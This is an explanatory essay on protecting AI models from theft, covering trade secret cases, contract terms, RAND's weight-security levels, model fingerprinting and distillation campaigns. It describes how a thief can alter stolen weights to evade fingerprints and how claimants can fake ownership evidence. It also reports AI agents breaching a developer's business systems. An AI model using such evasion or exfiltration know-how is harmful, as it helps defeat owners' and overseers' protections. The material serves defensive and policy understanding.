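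An AI developer could look for a similar leap in a rival's model. But leading laboratories release better models all the time, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of where it came from. Identical weights would be far stronger evidence, as they were for Douyin in Beijing, but stealing know-how doesn't produce them.

### What engineers take with them

Engineers who change employers can take their skills and general experience with them, but not their old employer's files. The EU Trade Secrets Directive doesn't restrict employees' use of experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal court can't bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows.

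Courts in some American states go further to protect employers by accepting the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. It holds that a former employee whose new job is sufficiently similar will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, so a court may intervene before any secret has leaked. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, rejects the doctrine. Tishler traces this to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a California court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a promise not to compete, which California law generally refuses to enforce.

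In practice, it is hard to separate an employee's skill from her employer's trade secrets. Suppose an engineer spent two years finding out which of forty training methods fail at large scale. The written list can be a trade secret, and she may not copy it or recite it to her new employer. But when a colleague there proposes one of the failed methods, she will probably look doubtful, and the new employer will save a great deal of compute. A court can't make her forget the results, and her old employer will rarely find out about the conversation. A developer can deny a departing employee a copy of its weights, but it can't take back what she learned by making them.

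Early court orders can weaken a later case. xAI obtained a temporary order barring Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its information, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. That protected xAI's secrets, but as Tishler points out, it also left xAI unable to argue that OpenAI had used Li's knowledge.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors had more success against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022, while he was becoming involved with Chinese technology companies. A later indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files, which described the chips, networking and software behind the supercomputers Google uses to train large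 models.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing in October, when the US State Department sanctioned his business network.

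Ding's prosecutors had an easier task than xAI because they were pursuing the person who took the files. The federal crime includes copying a secret without authority for someone else's economic benefit, so they did not have to trace Google's designs into a finished Chinese system. The case is still not very reassuring for developers, because Ding got the files out through a theft that the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

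CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counted a record 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024, and a 92 per cent rise in AI-related filings from the first half of the year. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that OpenAI now faces similar accusations from Apple, which says at least 11 more of its former employees kept or used its proprietary information when they left for OpenAI. Apple alleges misconduct "at the organizational level", a link to the employer that xAI failed to make.

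### Whom the terms of use bind

Most developers forbid customers to use their models for harmful purposes or to build competing models. American courts usually treat such terms as a contract if the site gives users reasonable notice of them, and the large developers do. Henderson and Lemley consider this requirement easy to meet, but they doubt that the terms protect developers much, because a contract binds only its parties. Suppose a customer promises not to train a rival model and then posts a thousand of the model's answers on a forum, where a competitor collects them. Neither has broken a promise, because the customer didn't train a model and the competitor never agreed to the terms.

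Open-weight licences have the same weakness. A licence ordinarily works because copying without it would infringe copyright. If weights have no copyright, the licence is at most a contract with whoever accepted it, and people regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing. The clause requiring large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3 might therefore not bind a host that downloaded such a copy.

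### Terms that recreate copyright

Even a customer who clicked "I agree" may have a defence to a contract claim. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption, and contract law is mostly state law. Courts typically ask whether the claim involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim, but they disagree about whether the customer's promise is enough.

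In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings under a licence restricting their use, and a buyer put them online. The listings had no copyright, but the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow that decision. The appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, when the website Genius accused Google of copying song lyrics in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim as equivalent to a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley see courts in the Second and Sixth Circuits moving in this direction, and perhaps those in the Ninth, which includes California.

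Like Genius, a developer that forbids customers to copy its weights or reuse its outputs is trying to stop people from copying something in which it probably has no copyright. A ban on using the model to write fraudulent emails is easier to defend, because it restricts what customers do with the model, and copyright law has no such rule.

Clauses that forbid competition, unlike those that forbid fraud, also face problems under antitrust law and public policy. A company may generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it offers to deal on condition that the other side doesn't compete. In 2024 a Californian court allowed a claim alleging that LinkedIn had given better access to its data to firms that signed non-competition agreements. If the developer does have a copyright, it may run into the doctrine of copyright misuse instead. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990),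 an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because its owner had used the licence to forbid competition for 99 years.

These arguments are strongest against standard terms that millions of people accept without reading. A large customer that negotiates and signs a contract is less likely to escape it, especially where courts follow *ProCD*. Standard terms may also deter people who never challenge them in court.

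Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2024, found that developers had suspended accounts, but they found no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for breach of such terms. They thought that sexual images of real people made without consent would have been a perfect test case, because the licences for Stability AI's image models forbid harassment and the abuse was widespread. San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued over such images, and the defendants were websites that used altered open models.

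Microsoft came closer to testing contract terms in December 2024, when it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to make its Azure OpenAI service produce forbidden images. But it relied mainly on statutes about computer intrusion, racketeering and intellectual property, so the case was a poor test of whether courts will enforce an ordinary customer's promise.

California's AI Transparency Act uses licence terms. Developers must require their licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, which would also bind people who never accepted a licence.

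### A stranger downloads secret weights

If someone with no connection to the developer downloads a closed model's weights from a public file-sharing site, the developer can't enforce contract terms against them because they never agreed to any. The developer has to rely on trade secret law.

A stranger who downloads a file that a thief posted is liable only if he knew or had reason to know where it came from. Downloading is a deliberate act, so he can't claim, as OpenAI's interviewers could, that he received the file passively. But he has little reason to suspect theft if the file is called "model_final" and doesn't name an owner. A folder marked with the developer's name and "internal only" is closer to the Genentech report. An AI engineer who recognises the model also has less excuse than a curious student.

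The developer can improve its position against an unwitting recipient of stolen weights by writing to him. Once he knows the weights are stolen, any further use or disclosure can be misappropriation, provided they are still secret. If one of the developer's employees posted the weights by accident, the American statute gives more protection to a recipient who had materially changed his position before learning of the mistake, for instance by building a product on the model. A European court may let someone who began using the secret in good faith pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would harm him disproportionately.

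Whether the weights are still secret depends on how far they have spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), Andrew Bunner had republished a program for unlocking DVDs that he found online. A California appeals court said that an obscure or brief enough internet posting doesn't necessarily destroy a trade secret, but this program had spread so widely that the court refused to uphold an injunction against him. A developer that gets its weights taken down within an hour, after three downloads, could probably still get an order against all three people. After a week and ten thousand downloads, it would probably be too late, and someone who then downloaded the file for the first time could run the model even if he knew whose it was.

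## Stolen and leaked weights, and how an owner can prove a copy

In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA (later Llama) and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which has people who download a file pass pieces of it on to others, so each new copy made the files easier to get. The largest version had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each that is 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in about three hours.

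By sending takedown notices, Meta could at best get websites to delete their copies. It couldn't remove the copies on private computers, and anyone who had one could share it again. Damages could not have restored Meta's control over who had the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) reports that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, has leaked irretrievably. It cites Llama and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

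An owner that wants to keep a model to itself therefore has to stop the first copy from getting out. If that fails, the owner needs a way to recognise a copy that may have been altered and renamed.

### What RAND's five security levels withstand

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to work out what it would take to prevent the theft of model weights. It listed 38 ways someone could get a model's weights, from exploiting neglected software updates to bribery and military takeover. It then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

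| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with far less money but with access |
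| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists for years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most to a company worried about foreign governments, because RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year. A developer at level 3 is therefore exposed to attacks that a major state carries out routinely.

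The upper levels are expensive and make work much less convenient. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving users. That exception matters because developers earn their money by serving users over the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It thought the missing measures might take around five years to develop and install.

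The experts agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to own a strong machine intelligence, because it would be an obvious target for such an operation.

A model's large file size helps its owner protect it. If the hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the building, a model as large as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) would take 18 days to copy out, rather than the 21 minutes it takes on a fast business line. That rate would still allow about 170,000 words of answers a second. RAND includes such limits at level 4, but its experts disagreed about them too. Some considered them incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective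 and very harmful to it.

RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. Weights are much harder to protect from the developer's own government if it is willing to use its powers at home.

### Why ideas are harder to guard

Securing the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, applies the same five levels to that knowledge, which it defines as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. With the help of 20 experts, it identifies 44 routes by which this knowledge can leak. Most come from the earlier report. Six are new, mainly because people can tell each other ideas.

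Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but a training technique exists in code, documents, messages and the heads of everyone who uses it. Many valuable techniques fit into a few sentences, so limiting how fast data leaves a building doesn't stop them from leaking. The experts thought that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. The most valuable ideas aren't reliably the ones that take longest to describe, so a company can't protect a few prized secrets and relax about the rest.

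Whether stolen weights or a stolen technique is more valuable depends on the thief. Weights provide a working model at once. A thief with only the technique needs compute, data and good engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they build afterwards. The potential gain is large, since better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

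Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, where employees learn only what their own work requires. Researchers make progress partly by talking to one another, so this slows the research it protects. At levels 4 and 5 it comes with shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and some of the measures may be impossible without a government's help. A private company might therefore need a state as a partner to keep its methods from the strongest states.

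### Where developers stood in 2026

RAND's 2024 report listed eight urgent measures, including giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up programmes against insider threats, and found that leading developers had not yet fully adopted them. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers might already have the measures that the two lowest security levels require for protecting ideas, and could probably begin on the third. This is a general estimate, not an audit of any company. If it is right, the typical developer could keep its methods from a lone hacker, but perhaps not from a criminal syndicate or its own staff.

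Two incidents that became public in October 2026 fit that picture. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials describe the device as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A microphone is poorly suited to stealing terabytes of weights, but it could record someone explaining a training technique in a minute.

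In the second incident, the security startup Cathedral set AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, to look for a way into Anthropic. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got into the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

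Neither incident is much evidence that the weights are safe. The assurances come from the companies themselves, and RAND observes that most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years. The Anthropic case does suggest that a security failure in a company's office systems need not expose the weights, provided the company keeps the two separate.

### Recognising an altered copy from its weights

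If a thief runs the stolen file unchanged, anyone who can open it can prove the copying by comparing its weights with the original's. A careful thief will change the file first. He can fine-tune the model on new data, round the weights to fewer digits, delete the less important ones, or rearrange them without changing the model's answers. The owner then needs a fingerprint that is still detectable after these changes.

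Some fingerprints are natural byproducts of ordinary training, so an owner can look for them even if it took no precautions before the theft. The owner has to plant others, which engineers often call watermarks, before the model gets out. These watermarks are different from the marks that identify text as AI-generated. Checking for either kind of fingerprint may require access to the suspect model's weights, or may need only the answers that any customer can get.

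*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reads a natural fingerprint from a model's weights. A thief can make this difficult by changing many of the weights without affecting the model's output. If a model used two of its numbers, 6 and 4, only by multiplying them, the thief could replace them with 12 and 2, and the product would still be 24. Large blocks of weights in a transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each word in a text affects the others, work in much the same way. The thief can transform one block and apply the opposite transformation to its partner, or shuffle the order of the entries throughout the model.

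SELF therefore ignores the individual weights and combines the paired blocks so that the thief's two transformations cancel out. It then computes the singular values and eigenvalues of the combined blocks. These values describe how strongly a table of numbers stretches space in various directions, and shuffling does not change them. SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, then adds up the differences between two models' lists to get the distance between them.

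Zhang and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In the main comparison, known descendants of the two models had distances below 21, and ten independently trained models had distances above 34. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off at 24, partly by looking at the gap between these two groups, so a new set of models would be a more demanding test. When they trained a copy to escape detection, its performance collapsed before its distance reached 17. The margin is smaller for drastically altered copies. A descendant of the Llama model that had been cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion had a distance of 23.25.

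Other natural fingerprints can make unrelated models look related. Several earlier methods compare models' internal representations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading a text. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared these representations across seven unrelated models. On a scale where 1 means identical, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although one well-known method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. One small Qwen model resembled a larger, separately trained Qwen model (0.685) more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

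The likely explanation is that models trained on similar text learn similar things. When Tang and colleagues reset all seven models to random weights, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. A court told only that two models were "70 per cent similar" could easily find against a developer that had copied nothing. The competitors most likely to be accused are also the most likely to have trained on the same public web pages.

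### Recognising a copy from its answers

An owner usually can't open a suspect's weights, but it can often buy access to the suspect's service and ask questions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, present a planted fingerprint for this situation, called PROSE. It works as follows:

1. The owner picks a subject, such as school mathematics, and draws up a private list of sentence structures for stating a conclusion. A structure fixes how the parts of the sentence relate to one another and leaves the wording free.
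2. A second model writes answers whose conclusions follow these structures. A program checks each answer and discards the failures.
3. The owner fine-tunes its model on an equal mixture of these answers and ordinary material, so that the habit appears in mathematics and hardly anywhere else.
4. To test a suspect, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics questions and counts the conclusions that follow one of the structures. More than 22 matches count as proof.

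The threshold of 22 matches allows for coincidence. Sun and colleagues estimated from unmarked models that an accidental match happens at most 2.95 per cent of the time, or about 3 times in 100 questions. They added a margin of about 19, which should limit false accusations to one in 1,000 unmarked models. Marked models produce between 96 and 100 matches under normal conditions.

Sun and colleagues marked three models of 3 to 7 billion weights and tested each under 19 conditions, which included removing half of the weights and translating the answers into another language and back. PROSE detected the mark in all 57 cases and produced no false positives. The detection rate is impressive, though the 57 cases are repeated tests of only three models. The lack of false positives is much weaker evidence, because only three unmarked models were tested. A test that wrongly flagged half of all unmarked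 models would still have a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of the three. The low rate of accidental matches on single questions is better evidence that false positives are rare.

PROSE also assumes that the thief never learns the private structures. If he did, he could rewrite every conclusion before a customer saw it.

Owners that planted nothing in their model have to rely on a natural fingerprint, which is fainter when they can see only the suspect model's answers. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, collect those answers and feed them to the owner's model and three public models. Each model computes the probability of every successive word. If the pattern of probabilities places the suspect closer to the owner's model than to the public ones, that suggests the suspect descends from the owner's model. When set to wrongly flag 3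 per cent of unrelated models, the method identified every descendant of one model, between 87 and 93 per cent of the descendants of four others, and only 54 per cent of those of Llama 3.1 8B.

A false-positive rate of 3 per cent is tolerable for deciding whom to investigate but far too high for a verdict. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, ten of which are copies. If the test catches nine of the copies and wrongly flags about 30 of the other 990 models, fewer than one in four of the flagged models will be a copy.

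### What a rare coincidence is worth

The simplest planted fingerprint is a set of secret prompts, each with an odd answer that the owner has trained its model to give. Say there are 20 prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the expected answer to any one of them. If the prompts are independent, the chance of exactly five matches is

15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 1.33 in a million,

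where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five prompts out of 20. Adding the chances of six or more brings the total to about 1.37 in a million. If a single suspect, accused for other reasons, gives five of the expected answers, coincidence is a very poor explanation.

The figure is less convincing if the owner searches many models. If it tests 10,000 unrelated models, the chance that at least one reaches five matches is about 1.4 per cent. If it tests a million, it should expect one or two. PROSE has this problem even in smaller searches, since a method that allows one false accusation in 1,000 could produce five in a search through 5,000 models. The problem is fairly easy to fix when accidental matches are rare. Requiring six matches instead of five cuts the chance of coincidence about fortyfold, and the owner can also retest any suspect model with prompts it has held back.

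The assumptions behind the calculation are a bigger worry. If the real chance of an accidental match is 5 per cent, not 1 per cent, an unrelated model reaches five matches about 2.6 times in 1,000, nearly 1,900 times as often as at 1 per cent. The matches may also not be independent. If the owner took its odd answers from an obscure web page and the rival trained on the same page, all 20 matches would have one innocent cause. An expert witness who quotes "one in a million" should have to say which unrelated models she tested to get the 1 per cent, and whether they resemble the defendant's.

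### False claims of ownership

A dishonest claimant can use the same arithmetic to claim a model it had no part in making. It makes up an answer to each of 2,000 strange prompts, then tries the prompts on a competitor's service. If 1 per cent of the answers match by chance, it finds about 20 matches, which it presents as its secret fingerprint. The competitor's model matches on all 20, and the formula puts the odds of coincidence at one in 10⁴⁰. But the formula is valid only if the claimant chose the prompts before seeing the model's answers.

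Zhang and colleagues show a more refined version of this trick, in which a claimant can tune the inputs to one earlier method until two unrelated models appear related. This is part of their case for using only the weights, where the claimant has no inputs to choose. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to natural fingerprints more generally, because anyone with access to a model can extract one and claim it as their own.

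The obvious safeguard is to make the owner commit to a test in advance. In iSeal, a registration authority gives the owner a set of texts and a random key, drawn from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The key determines how a separate program scrambles the texts, and the owner trains its model to unscramble them. In a dispute, a judge sends scrambled text to the suspect model. A copy returns something close to the original text, which an unrelated model cannot do. Because the authority assigned the key and the texts, the claimant could not have chosen them to fit the defendant's model. Xiong and colleagues report that the method succeeded on all 12 models they tried, against more than ten kinds of attack.

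An owner that reveals a secret prompt in court shows the thief which answer to train away, and the thief can share the prompt with others who hold copies, so each lawsuit uses up part of the evidence for the next. iSeal addresses this by letting the judge use a different text each time, and Xiong and colleagues argue that knowing a few of these texts doesn't help anyone remove the rest. The method requires a judge and a registry that both sides trust, and it doesn't help with models that leaked before anyone registered them.

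A thief might also plant his own mark in the stolen copy and claim to be the original owner. Examining both files should settle the dispute, because his copy carries two marks and the original carries one, unless he has removed the first. Proving that the copying was wrongful is harder. Models that two companies built from the same open-weight model will look related, and a licensed customer's version looks just like a thief's. Besides the fingerprint, the owner needs records of who had permission to use the model and in what ways.

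### When the courts will not act

Suppose a company abroad is selling access to a stolen model, and the courts there refuse to hear the owner's case. The owner loses its best evidence, because SELF needs a trusted examiner with authorised access to the suspect's weights, and nobody with power over the company will grant that access. Tests that use only the model's answers still work from anywhere, as long as the owner can get an account. But if a ministry or a firm runs the copy only for its own staff, no outsider can query it, and the owner may never learn that it exists.

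A convincing test result is useful where the seller, or someone the seller depends on, has something to lose, but it won't by itself shut down a copy running in another country. An owner can send the results to the seller's cloud host or its large customers in friendlier countries, which could then no longer claim under trade secret law that they didn't know. Governments can also act without a foreign court's cooperation, as the US State Department did when it sanctioned Linwei Ding's business network.

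These measures hurt a company that wants foreign customers, foreign investors or a steady supply of imported chips, but they have little effect on one that serves its home market on machines it already owns. They are weakest where the government that controls the courts also uses the model.

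## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights. It opens an account, asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In 2026 American developers and the US government accused Chinese companies of secretly distilling competitors' models on an enormous scale.

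Distillation is harder to stop than theft of a model's weights. A developer can keep the weights in a guarded building, but it earns its money by sending out answers, which others can use to train their own models.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation has three steps:

1. The copier collects questions in the areas where it wants its student to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, with the working if the teacher shows it.
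3. It adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives the recorded answers a higher probability.

The last step works like pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages. Suppose the question is x and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The student assigns each token a probability p, given the question and the tokens before it. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for this answer is

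L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)].

The copier averages this loss over all the recorded answers. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Its chance of producing the whole answer is the product, 0.1, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that, 2.30. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the chance rises to 0.648 and the loss falls to 0.43.

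Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, explain that a student learns more if it also sees the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v, the loss at each position becomes

−Σ q(v) log p(v),

summed over every token in the vocabulary. A teacher that wavers between "big" and "large" thereby reveals that the two words are nearly interchangeable, which a single recorded answer would not show.

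Many developers now withhold these probabilities, which slows copying but doesn't prevent it. If the copier asks the same question many times, the teacher will choose each token about in proportion to its probabilities, so the average loss approaches the same sum, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In principle, then, text alone is enough to reproduce the teacher's behaviour on the questions asked. How the student behaves on other questions depends on how well it generalises.

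### What passes to the student

The copier doesn't get the teacher's weights, architecture, training data or code. A test such as SELF, which checks whether two models' weights are related, would therefore find no relation if the copier started from its own model.

The student seems to learn more than the answers to particular questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or computer intrusion even when the collected answers contain little about either. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. The teacher's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the student.

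In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil its R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, into a student with 32 billion. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 97.3 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the student scored 94.3. The gap was wider on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5 per cent and the student 62.1. The student was already a capable open-weight model, so distillation doesn't account for its whole score. DeepSeek could also train it on R1's full working, which developers of closed models usually hide.

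It is much harder for outsiders to tell how much a company gained by distilling someone else's model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes this and adds that the gain probably varies with the ability copied and the copier's skill.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is one request and its answer.

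| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 1 per cent. But DeepSeek's graded answers may have been disproportionately useful, because a student model can use grades to learn from its own attempts.

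Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It alleges that the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. It identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it.

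OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to the memo, which Just Security quotes, DeepSeek's staff wrote software that automatically queried American models and collected the answers for training. OpenAI also accused them of getting around its access restrictions by disguising where their requests came from. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

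*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, which it attributed to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and Moonshot AI's at over 23 million. It also alleged that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work.

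In July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the more specific charge that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, points out that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew. Anthropic's September account supports him only in part. Anthropic described Moonshot AI as drawing mostly on Claude Opus, an older line of models, and named Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, as the company that had tried to distil Fable. Kimi K3's results are therefore poor evidence of how much a copier can extract from the best model.

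The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory in September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, which they called "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

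China denies the accusations. In April, its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. A spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered reporters' questions about the advisory.

Most of the public detail comes from the companies that say they were copied, and they have an interest in how it is interpreted. Anthropic, for example, supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. The number of accounts and the technical traces make it hard to doubt that some copying happened, but they are much weaker evidence that distillation explains most of the Chinese laboratories' success.

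### What a campaign costs

A rough estimate shows why distillation is tempting. Assume that an average exchange has 1,000 tokens in the request and 3,000 in the answer, and that the developer charges $5 per million tokens for requests and $25 per million for answers. One exchange then costs

1,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 3,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.08.

At that price, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account cost about $1.3 million, and Alibaba's 151 million about $12 million. If the exchanges were ten times as long, which is possible for programming tasks, the figures would be $13 million and $121 million. If training a leading model costs $1 billion, the February campaigns together cost between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent of that.

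The comparison understates the copier's costs because it leaves out the cost of building a capable student model. Sixteen million answers of 3,000 tokens come to 48 billion tokens, about a third of 1 per cent of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3. That is too little to pre-train a large model from scratch, so the copier has to train its own base model on other text or take an open-weight one. Either way, it needs compute and good engineers. But a copier that uses stolen cards or buys recorded conversations from a reseller may pay well below the list price for the answers.

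DeepSeek startled investors by reporting a training cost of $5.6 million. The American agencies object that this leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the estimated eight cents an exchange, ten million exchanges would raise the total to only $6.4 million. The objection is stronger if it concerns what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good training data without a teacher model. Nobody outside the company knows that figure, but it could be many times larger.

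### What a developer could sue for

If Anthropic sued one of these laboratories, it would have trouble identifying what the laboratory took. It could not simply claim the answers as its property, because developers' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, and text without a human author probably has no copyright.

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models, but even if courts enforce those terms, they don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them. This is a serious gap because conversations with a model can be resold. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from services that ordinary people were using. A company that buys conversations this way hasn't promised Anthropic anything about them.

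Fraud fits the facts better. Opening accounts under false names with stolen cards is wrong whoever owns the answers, and Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, may suit these cases better than trade secret law. But the fraud is in how the copier gained access. A company that distilled Claude through an account opened in its own name and fully paid for would break the terms of use without deceiving anyone about who it was.

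Trade secret law would come closest to protecting the model's abilities, but an answer any customer can buy is hardly secret, and the law permits reverse engineering. A developer has a stronger argument about the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers, because the developer deliberately keeps this from customers and several of the alleged campaigns targeted it. According to Just Security, whether outputs extracted in bulk can be trade secrets is a novel question. Even a developer that won on this point would find it hard to enforce a judgment against people in China.

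### The charge that developers did the same

American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. When Anthropic published its accusations, Elon Musk replied that the company was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a case about books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

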